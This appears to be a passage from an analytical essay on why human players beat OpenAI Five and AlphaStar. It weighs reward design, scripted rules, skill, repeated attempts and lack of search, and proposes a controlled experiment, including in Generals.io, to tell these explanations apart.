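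The rewards were an imperfect guide to winning. A team member accidentally found that setting 128 of the network's parameters to zero made it win about 55 percent of games against the unchanged version. The intermediate rewards stayed about the same, which OpenAI thinks is why training had not produced the improvement.

The rewards are harder to connect with the errors that people exploited. Each team's rewards counted against the other's, so OpenAI Five lost points whenever its opponents destroyed a tower. This should have taught it to resist split-pushing, the tactic of attacking several lanes at once. In a small experiment that rewarded only winning, the agent still learned to coordinate fights late in the game, so the intermediate rewards were not the only reason for fighting as a group.

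Hand-written rules are a more convincing explanation for some errors. In real games, each hero bought its main items in a fixed order, which repeat opponents could learn to predict. The rules also stopped buying consumable items after a certain time. If these included the wards that reveal invisible heroes, OpenAI Five would have become more vulnerable to invisibility in long games. Every human win in the Arena took more than 26 minutes. After its losses in August 2018, OpenAI listed removing the last scripted logic among the improvements it thought the system needed.

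None of this can explain both systems. AlphaStar chose its own units and buildings, and it received +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discount for time. It sometimes received extra rewards for following human strategies, but it had no short horizon that would make it neglect the end of the game. An agent with an undiscounted reward may still have poor long-term judgement, because it has to learn which early decisions led to the result.

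### Stronger players and many attempts

The simplest explanation for OpenAI Five's losses at The International in August 2018 is that it was less skilled than its opponents. Berner and colleagues write that the team already suspected the system was not as good as the best humans. The Chinese players who beat it had career winnings averaging about $1 million. OpenAI (2019) attributes the later victory over OG to eight times as much training computation, and reports that the 2019 version won 99.9 percent of its games against the 2018 version. That figure overstates the newer version's advantage, because the games used rules that only the newer version had trained on, but the older version was clearly much weaker.

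If skill alone explains the human wins, ratings should predict the results, and practice against the agent should make little difference. AlphaStar's blind ladder games broadly fit this, since its win rates were close to the rating formula's predictions. The exception is early attacks with buildings, which did much better against AlphaStar than the players' ranks would suggest.

The Arena's winners were also strong. GamesBeat reports that 63 percent of them held Immortal rank, the highest in Dota 2, and the first winning team, Alpha Red, was professional.

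Many attempts can produce winners even if nobody has a good chance. If every team in the Arena had a 0.4 percent chance of winning each game, we would expect 29 human wins in 7,257 games, almost all by different teams. We would expect about as many wins if a hundred strong teams each had a 13 percent chance per game and played the average number of games, even if everyone else had no chance. The number of winning teams is therefore weak evidence of whether anyone found an exploit. Ten wins in a row by one team are much harder to explain by the number of attempts.

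Skill and learning are hard to separate because playing against an agent can also make people better at the game. OpenAI reports that dozens of professionals practised against its one-on-one bot, and the commentator Blitz said players had sped up their style to keep up with it. Someone who improves this way should also win more against other humans, whereas an exploit should help only against the agent.

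### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A better test would have the same people play many announced games against four versions of one agent, with and without search and with and without updates between games. Players would carry what they learned from one version to the next, so the order would need to vary. Four versions can appear in 24 orders, so 24 players could each take a different order and play 50 games against each version.

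Testing the updates also requires comparing two updated agents: one trained on positions from the games it lost, and one given the same amount of ordinary self-play. Without the second agent, an improvement might come from extra training alone. Testing the rewards and scripts would require additional versions that change only those parts.

| Main cause | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Human learning | Players win more with practice against frozen versions, but much less so against updated ones |
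| Unfamiliar situations | Training on positions from lost games stops a winning method, while ordinary self-play does not |
| Rewards or scripts | The same error survives both kinds of update and disappears when the reward or rule changes |
| Skill | Results stay close to what the players' ratings predict, with little change over 50 games |
| Lack of search | A frozen version with search resists practised players better than an equally strong version without it |

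The last comparison requires the two versions to be equally strong, because search usually makes an agent better at the whole game. Researchers could give the version without search more training until both did equally well against people who had never faced either.

They would also have to choose the kind of search carefully. *PokaiTrainer* (2026) compares two kinds in competitive Pokémon, where both players choose their moves at the same time. One looks for an equilibrium, a set of move probabilities that an opponent cannot exploit. An opponent who knew those probabilities gained only 0.0003 per decision, on a scale from −1 to 1. When the agent always played its most probable move instead, the gain rose to 0.097. The other kind, a form of tree search, did equally well against fixed opponents but remained exploitable however the agent picked its moves. These measurements cover only the options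 the search considered, so the full game may offer other exploits.

Generals.io would be practical for the experiment. Its agent trained in seven days on four graphics processors, and its simulator can run more than 40 million turns a second on a single processor of that kind. At that speed, it could simulate many continuations within a half-second turn, although running the policy network in each would slow it down. The search would also still depend on guesses about what the fog hides. A game of 1,000 turns lasts just over eight minutes, so 200 games would take each player about 28 hours. In Dota 2, 200 full-length games would take 150 hours and require five people on every team.
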